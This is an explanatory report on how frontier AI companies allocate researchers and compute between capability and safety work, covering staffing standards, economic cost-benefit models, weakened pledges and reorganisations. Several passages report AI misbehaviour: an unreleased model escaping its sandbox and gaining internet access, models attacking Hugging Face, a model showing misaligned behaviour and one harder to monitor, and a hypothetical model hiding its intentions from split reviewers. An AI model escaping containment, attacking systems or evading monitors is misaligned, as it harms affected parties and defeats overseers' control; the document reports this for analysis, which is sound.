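# How AI companies divide researchers between capability and safety work

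## What counts as safety work and how companies assign people to it

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day and sells access to them. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their models are large neural networks, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and other data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Building one takes computing power, or compute, from many thousands of specialised chips, as well as researchers who know how to use those chips well. Few people have this skill, and the companies pay them heavily.

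Many researchers at AI companies could work either on making models more powerful or on keeping them from doing harm, so each company has to choose how many to assign to each kind of work. Judging that choice requires first defining safety work and deciding how much of it is enough.

### Kinds of staff and kinds of work

Only some of a frontier company's employees are researchers, who design and train the models. Product engineers turn a trained model into an app, a coding tool or a service that other firms' software can call, and sales and support staff find and keep customers. Safeguards staff protect the products in use by building filters, looking for abuse and shutting down accounts. Compliance staff make sure the company follows the law, industry standards and its own published safety rules.

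Capability work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Safety work is meant to stop models from causing harm, and includes alignment research (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing, safeguards and monitoring. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which an organisation chart does not show. A research department usually has people doing both kinds of work.

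Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. The company can read every number in the network, but it cannot directly read what the numbers represent, so the researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, a plan or an intention to deceive. A good method might expose a model that behaves well only when it expects a test. This is safety work by any definition, though the findings may also help colleagues build a better model. Side effects of safety work on capabilities, or of capability work on safety, are called spillovers.

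Testers of dangerous capabilities assess how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They might have it try to break into a computer system, or test how much it could help an amateur make a pathogen. This is compliance work as well as safety work, because companies have published rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that tie precautions to the results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

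Abuse analysts work on products that people already use. They find misuse, close the accounts involved and pass on what they learn to the people who build filters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists misuses of Claude that Anthropic reported: recruitment fraud, malware, the harvesting of login details, and a network of social media bots for political influence. Little of the analysts' work reaches the research literature, so measuring a company's safety effort by its publications would mostly miss it. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, and found four that dealt with moderation and filtering.

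Some people would deliberately leave out the abuse analyst because they use "safety" in a narrow sense, which covers only research on severe risks, such as humans losing control of advanced AI. The wide sense also covers the harms of present products. The two senses belong to different research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by their vocabulary. They found that 2,874 used only the terms of AI safety in the narrow sense, 2,959 used only the terms of AI ethics (fairness, accountability, bias), and 609 mixed them. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one community. Even if two people agreed on what every paper was about, the wide sense could give about twice as large a count of safety papers as the narrow one. Most of the papers were probably by people outside the frontier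 companies, so the proportions do not apply to company staff.

### The engineer who trains a model to follow instructions

The hardest job to classify as capability or safety work is training a model to follow instructions. After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Engineers collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This training makes the main model answer questions and, with the right judgments in the data, decline to explain how to build a bomb.

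There is a good case for calling this engineer's work safety work, because it gets a model to do what people intend, which is what alignment means. Strauss and colleagues also classify such work as alignment, which in their scheme includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless".

But "functional" and "helpful" are also qualities that customers pay for. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. OpenAI's main paper on the method, an earlier version of which was titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions", has about 13,000 citations. Few people will pay for a chatbot that ignores their questions, so a company that cared nothing about harm would still hire this engineer, but it is much less clear that it would hire the interpretability researcher.

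Roytburg and Miller separate helpfulness, the ability to reach a given goal, from harmlessness, the ability to do so without bad consequences. This suggests that time spent making a model better at what users ask is capability work, while time spent teaching it to refuse, admit ignorance or avoid deceiving people is safety work. An engineer who splits the week evenly between the two would count as half a full-time equivalent (FTE) for safety. In practice, one training run often serves both purposes, and it is hard to say how many hours went to each. A company can therefore count the whole team as safety staff, or none of it, without lying.

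The share of research that counts as safety work depends heavily on the definition. Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI and kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "safety" and "alignment" but also "evaluation", "testing" and "benchmarking". About half the papers passed. They then had a language model check whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability, which left about one eighth of the original set. Published headcounts of safety staff also depend on the definition, so a safety share (safety staff divided by a stated total) means little unless one knows who is counted in each figure.

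Company-wide labels don't show which employees do safety work. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company" on the web page announcing its planned share sale. That may be a fair account of why the firm exists, but the label also covers employees who aren't safety staff, such as salespeople.

### How people and compute reach a team

A company's leaders decide how many people to hire, roughly in which groups, and how much compute each group may use. AI agents now do much of the daily work, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Leaders also reorganise the groups, which can change what many people work on without anyone being hired or fired. In 2026 OpenAI merged ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for outside developers into one product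 organisation under its president, Greg Brockman. The company dropped side projects to do this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

Companies budget compute separately from staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, presents an economist's model in which three uses compete for the same chips: capability research, safety research and serving customers. In its share prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that leadership can direct it to any of these uses. The model starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. These shares are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements of any company. Gan does cite one real figure, from a frontier company's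 2026 accounts: at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which leaves leadership a large share to allocate.

Managers then bid for shares of both budgets. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute allocation every quarter. Brockman told Tae Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about dividing it. A manager who wins five new posts but no chips gains little, because the new people cannot run large experiments. Some safety work, by contrast, uses compute without needing many people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own models adds about 20 percent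 in computing overhead.

Researchers also have a say in where they work. A person with rare skills can usually choose among several teams before joining, ask for a transfer later, and leave if the company refuses. A manager with an approved post on a safety team still has to find someone who wants it and can do it. An unfilled post may therefore mean that leadership did not care to fill it, or that the right person preferred to train the next model.

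Rival companies also compete for researchers. In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab left within days of one another to return to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The startup was then valued at $12 billion, and its head, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. When even founders can leave this quickly, research managers can't assume they will have the same team next quarter.

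Events can also change a company's plans. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. In its own account, OpenAI listed three lines of work: securing the research environments, monitoring the models' written reasoning more widely, and alignment research. Securing the environments is largely security engineering, which people who had never thought of themselves as safety researchers could presumably take up more quickly than alignment research.

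Assigning people has recently become more complicated because one employee now directs a good deal of work by AI agents. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher can be an automated safety researcher. If so, assigning a person to a safety team increasingly means also assigning agents and the compute they need.

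### Three standards for "understaffed"

A team is understaffed if it has fewer people than some standard requires. People who argue about AI companies use at least three different standards and tend not to say which one they mean.

Judged by the company's own interest, a safety team is too small if adding one person would save or earn the company more than that person costs. The gains might come from avoiding lawsuits and scandals or from customers who want a reliable product.

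A second standard is whether a company keeps its public promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got that compute, and one said there had never been clear metrics. Although the pledge concerned chips rather than staff, it shows that holding a company to its own promises is appealing but difficult, because those promises are often hard to check.

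The widest standard is the interest of society, which includes everyone who gains from the technology or bears its risks. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their call concerns what society needs, so spending less does not by itself mean that a company has broken a promise.

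Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The first corresponds to the company's own interest, the second to society's, and the third to a very general public promise. This duty does not require a specific number of safety researchers.

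An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose a company employs ten testers, each costing $1 million a year, including compute. The first tester cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, the second by half a point, the third by a third of a point, and so on, because the early ones catch the obvious problems. An accident would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion.

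The tenth tester lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, which saves the company an expected $1 million, the same amount the tester costs. An eleventh would save about $909,000 and cost $1 million, so the company has no financial reason of its own to hire more than ten.

When the calculation includes the whole $5 billion, the eleventh tester prevents about $4.5 million of expected loss for the same $1 million, and hiring stays worthwhile up to the fiftieth. The team of ten is therefore forty people short of what would best serve society, because most of the damage falls on outsiders (economists call this an externality). If the company had also promised a full round of tests before every release, and its release schedule required fifteen people to run them, the same ten testers would be five short of the number needed to keep that promise.

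The gains and losses to society are harder to estimate than the example suggests. A salary may understate what society gives up when a gifted engineer tests models instead of building something useful. Gan's model includes a similar loss for compute by counting the services customers lose when more of it goes to safety research. The size of the loss to outsiders is even more uncertain. The example assumes $4 billion, but the same arithmetic would give two hundred testers if the loss were $19 billion and fifteen if it were $500 million.

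## The case that safety work is understaffed

In the invented example, a company with ten testers had enough of them for its own interest and was forty short by society's. Many AI researchers and some economists believe that real AI companies are in much the same position. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. The companies that build frontier AI say themselves that it could cause a catastrophe.
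2. Most of the harm would fall on people outside those companies.
3. Capability work earns a company money now, while safety work pays later or never.
4. Companies give safety a small share of their resources, considering the risk they describe.

Therefore, companies assign fewer people to safety than society's interest requires.

The argument does not require anyone to act in bad faith.

### Why a company would hire too few

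In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, quoted in *Affirmative safety* (2024), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement gives no probability, so someone could sign it while thinking the risk very small. Even so, these companies would find it awkward to defend a small safety team by saying there is little to worry about.

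If a model helped someone start a pandemic, nearly all the victims would be people who had never worked for its developer or owned its shares. The developer could not lose more than it has, so any damage beyond that would not affect its finances. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that without stronger rules companies may cut corners to get ahead, "leaving society to deal with the consequences".

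Capability work also pays sooner. A company can start selling a better model as soon as it is ready, whereas safety research often succeeds by preventing accidents, which brings in no revenue. Customers do pay for some safety work, such as training models to follow instructions. The difference is clearest for research on severe risks from models that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies cannot solve these problems just by training bigger models, so they are unlikely to get the solutions as a by-product of capability work.

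### Whether companies act on what they say

Executives who believe AI is dangerous could still spend more on safety than their companies' finances justify. But one of the main findings of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them on it.

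Much of the evidence that safety work is understaffed concerns politics. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, talks publicly about the risks, but the reviewers found the company "largely uncooperative on policy". OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and backtracked on legislation in Illinois within a month. Musk personally supported an earlier California bill, but xAI was silent on most policy questions.

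Lobbying is only indirect evidence about staffing, since a company could oppose a law and still employ a large safety team. The companies' weakened promises are more relevant. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. According to the index, all four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, and some now make it depend on what competitors do. A company that no longer has to pause when its safety work falls behind has less reason to hire safety researchers.

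The index criticizes staffing most directly at xAI, where it found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and recommended building a substantial one. xAI did not return the institute's survey, so the reviewers had to rely on public information and could have missed a team that published nothing. But one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could do AI research. One would expect such gaps if the company had few people to run the tests. The index has little information on team sizes at the other companies. When asked for the size of their technical safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named the teams but gave no figures.

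As Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their views may help explain why no company got an overall grade above C+, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the companies' old and new safety rules.

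### A third of the research budget

In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and 24 colleagues made the best-known proposal for how much safety research is enough. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety. The work they have in mind ranges from interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities to reducing bias and defending against misuse.

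The paper justifies the figure briefly, citing "the stakes" and describing a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But a company that gave a third to safety and the rest to capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities. The Logic's *Bengio Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety* reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, so a third may be what all the co-authors could accept. The paper contains no calculation showing why the figure should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. If safety's share of budgets were similar, raising it to a third would mean at least a tenfold increase.

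No company has shown that it spends this much. Even OpenAI pledged only a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team. The most useful figure comes from compute data that Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so this share does not measure its whole safety effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

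That is a fair point, but it probably can't close the gap. Suppose compute makes up half of Anthropic's research budget. Safety compute would then be 3 percent of the budget, and the company would have to find another 30 percent from the half that goes to salaries and other costs, which means spending about 60 percent of that half on safety. Gan cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI which found that compute is the majority of AI companies' expenses. If this is also true of Anthropic's research budget, the required share is higher.

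Some advocates now ask for less than a third. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach a capability score well above today's. The figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The comparison at least gives a reason for the number, but reactor safety costs are weak evidence of how much safety research AI needs.

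### Jones's calculation

Economists can approach the question by asking what people would pay to avoid dying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where existential risk means a one-time chance that everyone dies.

Jones begins with the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, that value is $10 million, about what US government agencies use when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP.

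A 1 percent risk is low by the standards of the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

So far the calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's model drops this assumption. A typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on risk reduction *x*. At the end of a period of several years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

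u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the life that survivors go on to live, and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in chances of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption),

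where *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With values that Jones considers low (η = 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 years of consumption), the right-hand side is 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

For the full calculation Jones specifies how the risk responds to spending, first with a single baseline and then with 10 million simulations that draw values at random from these ranges:

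| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline of Jones's model, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. It falls to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about a future population as large as today's. The average across the simulations is 8.1 percent. The best level is at least 1 percent of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year, in about 65 percent of the simulations, and zero in 33 percent. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is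 way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These results count only people alive today, except in the variant with a future population. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appeal to the distant future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even with a 1 percent risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal". Their calculation assumes that giving up this consumption eliminates the risk.

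### Whether more staff would lower the risk

People may be willing to pay a lot for safety even if more spending would not make them safer. Jones takes this objection seriously, and two of the assumptions in the table are about how well spending works. If either were a fifth of its baseline value, the optimal spending in the model would be zero. The ranges are guesses and are not based on any record of what safety research has achieved. On slides from August 2025, Jones calls the argument "incomplete so far" because of the question of how effective the spending would be. Gan's model also assumes that more safety compute lowers the chance of catastrophe.

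The size of the risk is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have any incentive to. This objection does not apply to the other danger Jones describes, people using AI to create something like a lethal virus.

The model also seems to contain a mistake that makes its results too high. According to Jones's slides, spending a full year's GDP in the baseline would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That would cost about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Yet the model's optimal spending is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. This is probably because it measures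 income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. With matching units, optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

This weakens the case for spending whole percentage points of GDP, but hiring more safety staff would cost far less. If AI companies hired another thousand safety researchers for ten years, at the $1 million a year that each tester cost in the invented example, they would spend $10 billion, or about $30 for each American. At $10 million a life, that would be worth paying if it lowered each American's risk of death by three in a million, for example from 1 percent to 0.9997 percent. If the lives of people in other countries count too, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

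Jones's baseline implies that the thousand researchers would reduce the risk by a little over one in a million, which is not enough if only American lives count. But it assumes that the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the thousandth, which seems unlikely in a young field. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the open problems, so some of the easier discoveries may remain to be made. They also admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. But the case for more staff requires only that the work very slightly reduce a very large expected loss.

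## The case that companies staff safety adequately or that headcounts miss it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that safety work helps attract paying customers, which would give companies a commercial reason to do enough of it. OpenAI's research leadership wants safety work to happen alongside model development, where someone counting safety teams could easily miss it. One could also argue that few people are qualified for safety work. Some well-known AI researchers think the danger is exaggerated.

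### Safety as something customers buy

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

A bank that lets an AI agent work in its customer database needs the agent to follow instructions, admit when it can't finish a job, and ignore commands that a hacker has hidden in an email. An agent that invents figures or deletes records costs the bank money at once. The bank can test several models and buy the one that makes the fewest such mistakes, so a developer earns more by hiring people to prevent them. If most safety work were like this, companies would have as much reason to staff it properly as the rest of their product.

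Some research on severe risks also helps in this way. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024) points out that researchers who were mainly worried about far more capable systems developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

Anthropic also mentions safety to investors on the cover of its registration statement, where it describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. But after a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" and plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic doesn't expect investors to see all safety spending as good business, since a company has little reason to play down an expense that pays for itself.

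In the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers have much less reason to pay for reducing these risks. The bank will notice if its agent deletes records, but it can't tell that the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. If the stranger succeeded, most of the harm would fall on the millions of other victims.

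In the invented example of the company with ten testers, an eleventh would prevent about $3.6 million of expected losses to outsiders each year. Even if 100,000 business customers bore that whole loss in equal shares, the tester would be worth only $36 a year to each of them. Purchasing managers will not choose a supplier for $36 of protection that their companies would get even without paying for it, since a safer model protects everybody.

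Sales in 2026 suggest that businesses care more about what a model can do than about how safe it is. In July OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its best model yet for coding agents, and reported that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models (Zeff, WIRED). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that Astra is harder to monitor for misalignment. Yet Mowshowitz counts Astra's quality among the reasons why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. One quarter's sales have many causes, and Mowshowitz also mentions that people disliked several of Anthropic's models. Still, if businesses were avoiding models that are harder to monitor, one would expect Astra's release to have helped Anthropic.

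Amodei's argument is convincing for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. A company probably does hire enough people to prevent those, at least enough to serve its own interests. The argument is weak for harms that are rare, delayed or fall on people who aren't customers, which are the harms that worry people who call safety work understaffed.

### Safety work outside safety teams

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told WIRED that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. In a memo to staff that Zeff saw, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

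There are good practical reasons to integrate safety work into model development. A separate safety team that first sees a model when it is finished may find a serious problem a week before launch, when fixing it would mean repeating months of training. A safety researcher who helps choose the training data might prevent the problem. Integrated work is also hard to count. If 400 researchers outside the safety teams each spend a tenth of their time on safety, their work equals that of 40 full-time safety researchers, but a count of the safety teams would include none of it.

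Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, gave a similar explanation for two teams that OpenAI had dissolved, the Superalignment team and one that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Verge*'s *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Kolter, testifying in Elon Musk's court case against the company, said other teams were doing some of their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the company who had left its governance research staff, partly confirms this. He told Goldman in 2024 that some of the remaining safety researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

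A dispute in August 2026 shows that a team's name may reveal little about safety staffing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Someone counting teams could record the loss of a team or no change, depending on which account they believed.

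Gizmodo's generous explanation for OpenAI's frequent reorganisations is that the industry is immature and the points at which a product needs safety work may keep changing. Constantin worries that after the latest reorganisation "no single team now holds the whole picture". This could matter if a danger came from a combination of abilities. For example, if a model were fairly good at both hacking and hiding its intentions, two specialists who each checked one ability might both approve it.

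Google reorganised in the other direction, moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. The concern about spotting risks supports Chen's case for keeping safety staff close to the models. Headcounts can also overstate a company's safety work, because a transfer like this could make 90 people less effective without changing their number.

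Outsiders can't check how much integrated safety work a company does. They can't tell whether those 400 researchers spend a tenth of their time on safety or a hundredth, and the researchers themselves might struggle to say. Such work can also easily shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If a tight deadline reduced each person's share from 10 percent to 4, the company would lose 24 full-time equivalents of safety work with no layoffs or reorganisation for a journalist to report. The shorter release cycles that Chen describes make integration more useful, but they also make such losses more likely.

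OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will work inside the company to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will study models and systems, so they may never produce a figure for staff time. Their assessments could still be more useful to society than a headcount, since the point of employing safety researchers is to make models safer.

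But the assessors will depend partly on employees who speak frankly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and will weaken accountability to third parties. They have an obvious interest in this account, but they also know the work at first hand. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

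### The supply of qualified researchers

A company might want a bigger safety team but be unable to find the people. Research on severe risks from AI is a young field, and the careers of the three dismissed researchers suggest how small it is. Korbak wrote a doctoral thesis on aligning language models in the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI staffed its safety teams partly with people already doing safety work elsewhere, which doesn't increase the total number of safety researchers.

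Experienced researchers have to provide much of the training that new people need. A field with 50 experienced researchers who could each train two newcomers a year would grow to 150 people in the first year and, if the newcomers weren't ready to teach yet, to 250 in the second. No salary offer could get it to 1,000 by then. A company hiring from such a field faces a real shortage, though it may have helped cause it by training too few people earlier.

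Over a longer period, the supply of safety researchers depends on what companies offer. Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce too, and companies have responded by paying them enormous sums and luring founders away from rival startups. Money isn't the obstacle at Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A thousand more safety researchers at $1 million a year each would use less than 1 percent of that annually. Many of the people it would need may already work there, since many capability researchers have the technical skills for safety work. A company that never asks them to switch can't blame the labour market for a shortage of safety researchers, even if some would refuse or be bad at the work.

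An employer can also sincerely complain of a shortage when it doesn't want to pay more. Suppose the company with ten testers can attract an eleventh only by offering $1.1 million instead of $1 million, and must give the other ten the same raise to keep them. Hiring the eleventh tester would then cost the company $2.1 million a year, with $1.1 million going to the new person and $100,000 to each of the others. The company would save only about $909,000 in expected losses, so it leaves the post empty. Society would still gain about $4.5 million from filling it, and the raises aren't a loss to society because the testers gain what the company pays.

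Telling a real shortage of safety researchers from a choice to hire few would require knowing how many qualified applicants a company turns away, how long its safety posts stay empty, and how their pay compares with that of capability posts. AI companies rarely publish such figures. Senior vacancies are easier to see but are weak evidence either way. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, the company appointed Saachi Jain as interim head while it sought a permanent replacement. Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI, so the company had at least one plausible candidate on its staff.

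A severe shortage of researchers would mean that the companies deserve less of the blame for any understaffing, and that training more researchers would help more than urging companies to post more jobs. Safety work could still have too few people.

### Researchers who think the risk is overstated

Goldman reported in 2024 that many leading AI researchers considered the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped. They included Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain; Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford; and Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta. They said that AGI was decades away, that AI could help with what they saw as the true existential risks, such as climate change and future pandemics, and that fear of AGI would lead to laws that stifle innovation. If they are right, companies need fewer specialists in severe risks, and a small team may be more than enough.

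Later events have undermined their claim about timing. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a sandbox and gained access to the internet. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks recount that by September the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. These events don't show that AI is likely to kill everyone, but they do show that specialists in controlling AI systems have work to do now. A company that waited decades to hire them would have had nobody to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

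The sceptics' point about benefits is harder to answer. Moving a gifted researcher from capability work to safety sacrifices a real benefit if that person would otherwise have helped to build a model that speeds up the search for new vaccines. But AI companies already have a commercial reason to build such a model, because hospitals and drug companies will pay for it, whereas nobody pays them for preventing their models from causing a catastrophe.

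How small would the risk have to be for the sceptics' conclusion to follow? As calculated earlier, a thousand extra safety researchers would be worth their cost if they lowered each American's risk of death by three in a million. How hard that is depends on the size of the risk they start with:

| Risk that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk the researchers must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
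| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 could fairly call most public discussion of it overhyped and still favour hiring the thousand researchers, provided the researchers could remove 3 percent of that risk. At 1 in 100,000, the case for hiring them looks weak unless the estimate also counts lives outside the United States or smaller disasters. Staffing data can't show which row is right, because that depends on what future models will be able to do and how they will behave.

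The companies whose staffing is in question also can't easily use the sceptics' view to defend themselves. LeCun can say that a small safety team is enough without contradicting himself, but that would be harder for Anthropic, which has just warned investors that its technology could endanger humanity.

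## Whether safety researchers should work inside AI companies at all

People who call safety work understaffed and people who defend the companies mostly agree that a good safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic makes the world a little safer. Some critics doubt this because they think safety staff make a company look more trustworthy than it is, produce results that speed up capability work, and can't stop a release they consider dangerous. If these critics are right, AI companies shouldn't hire more safety researchers, and those already there should consider leaving.

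### Bengio's call to leave

In October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to former students and anyone who learned from Bengio's papers. Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race between them enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model.

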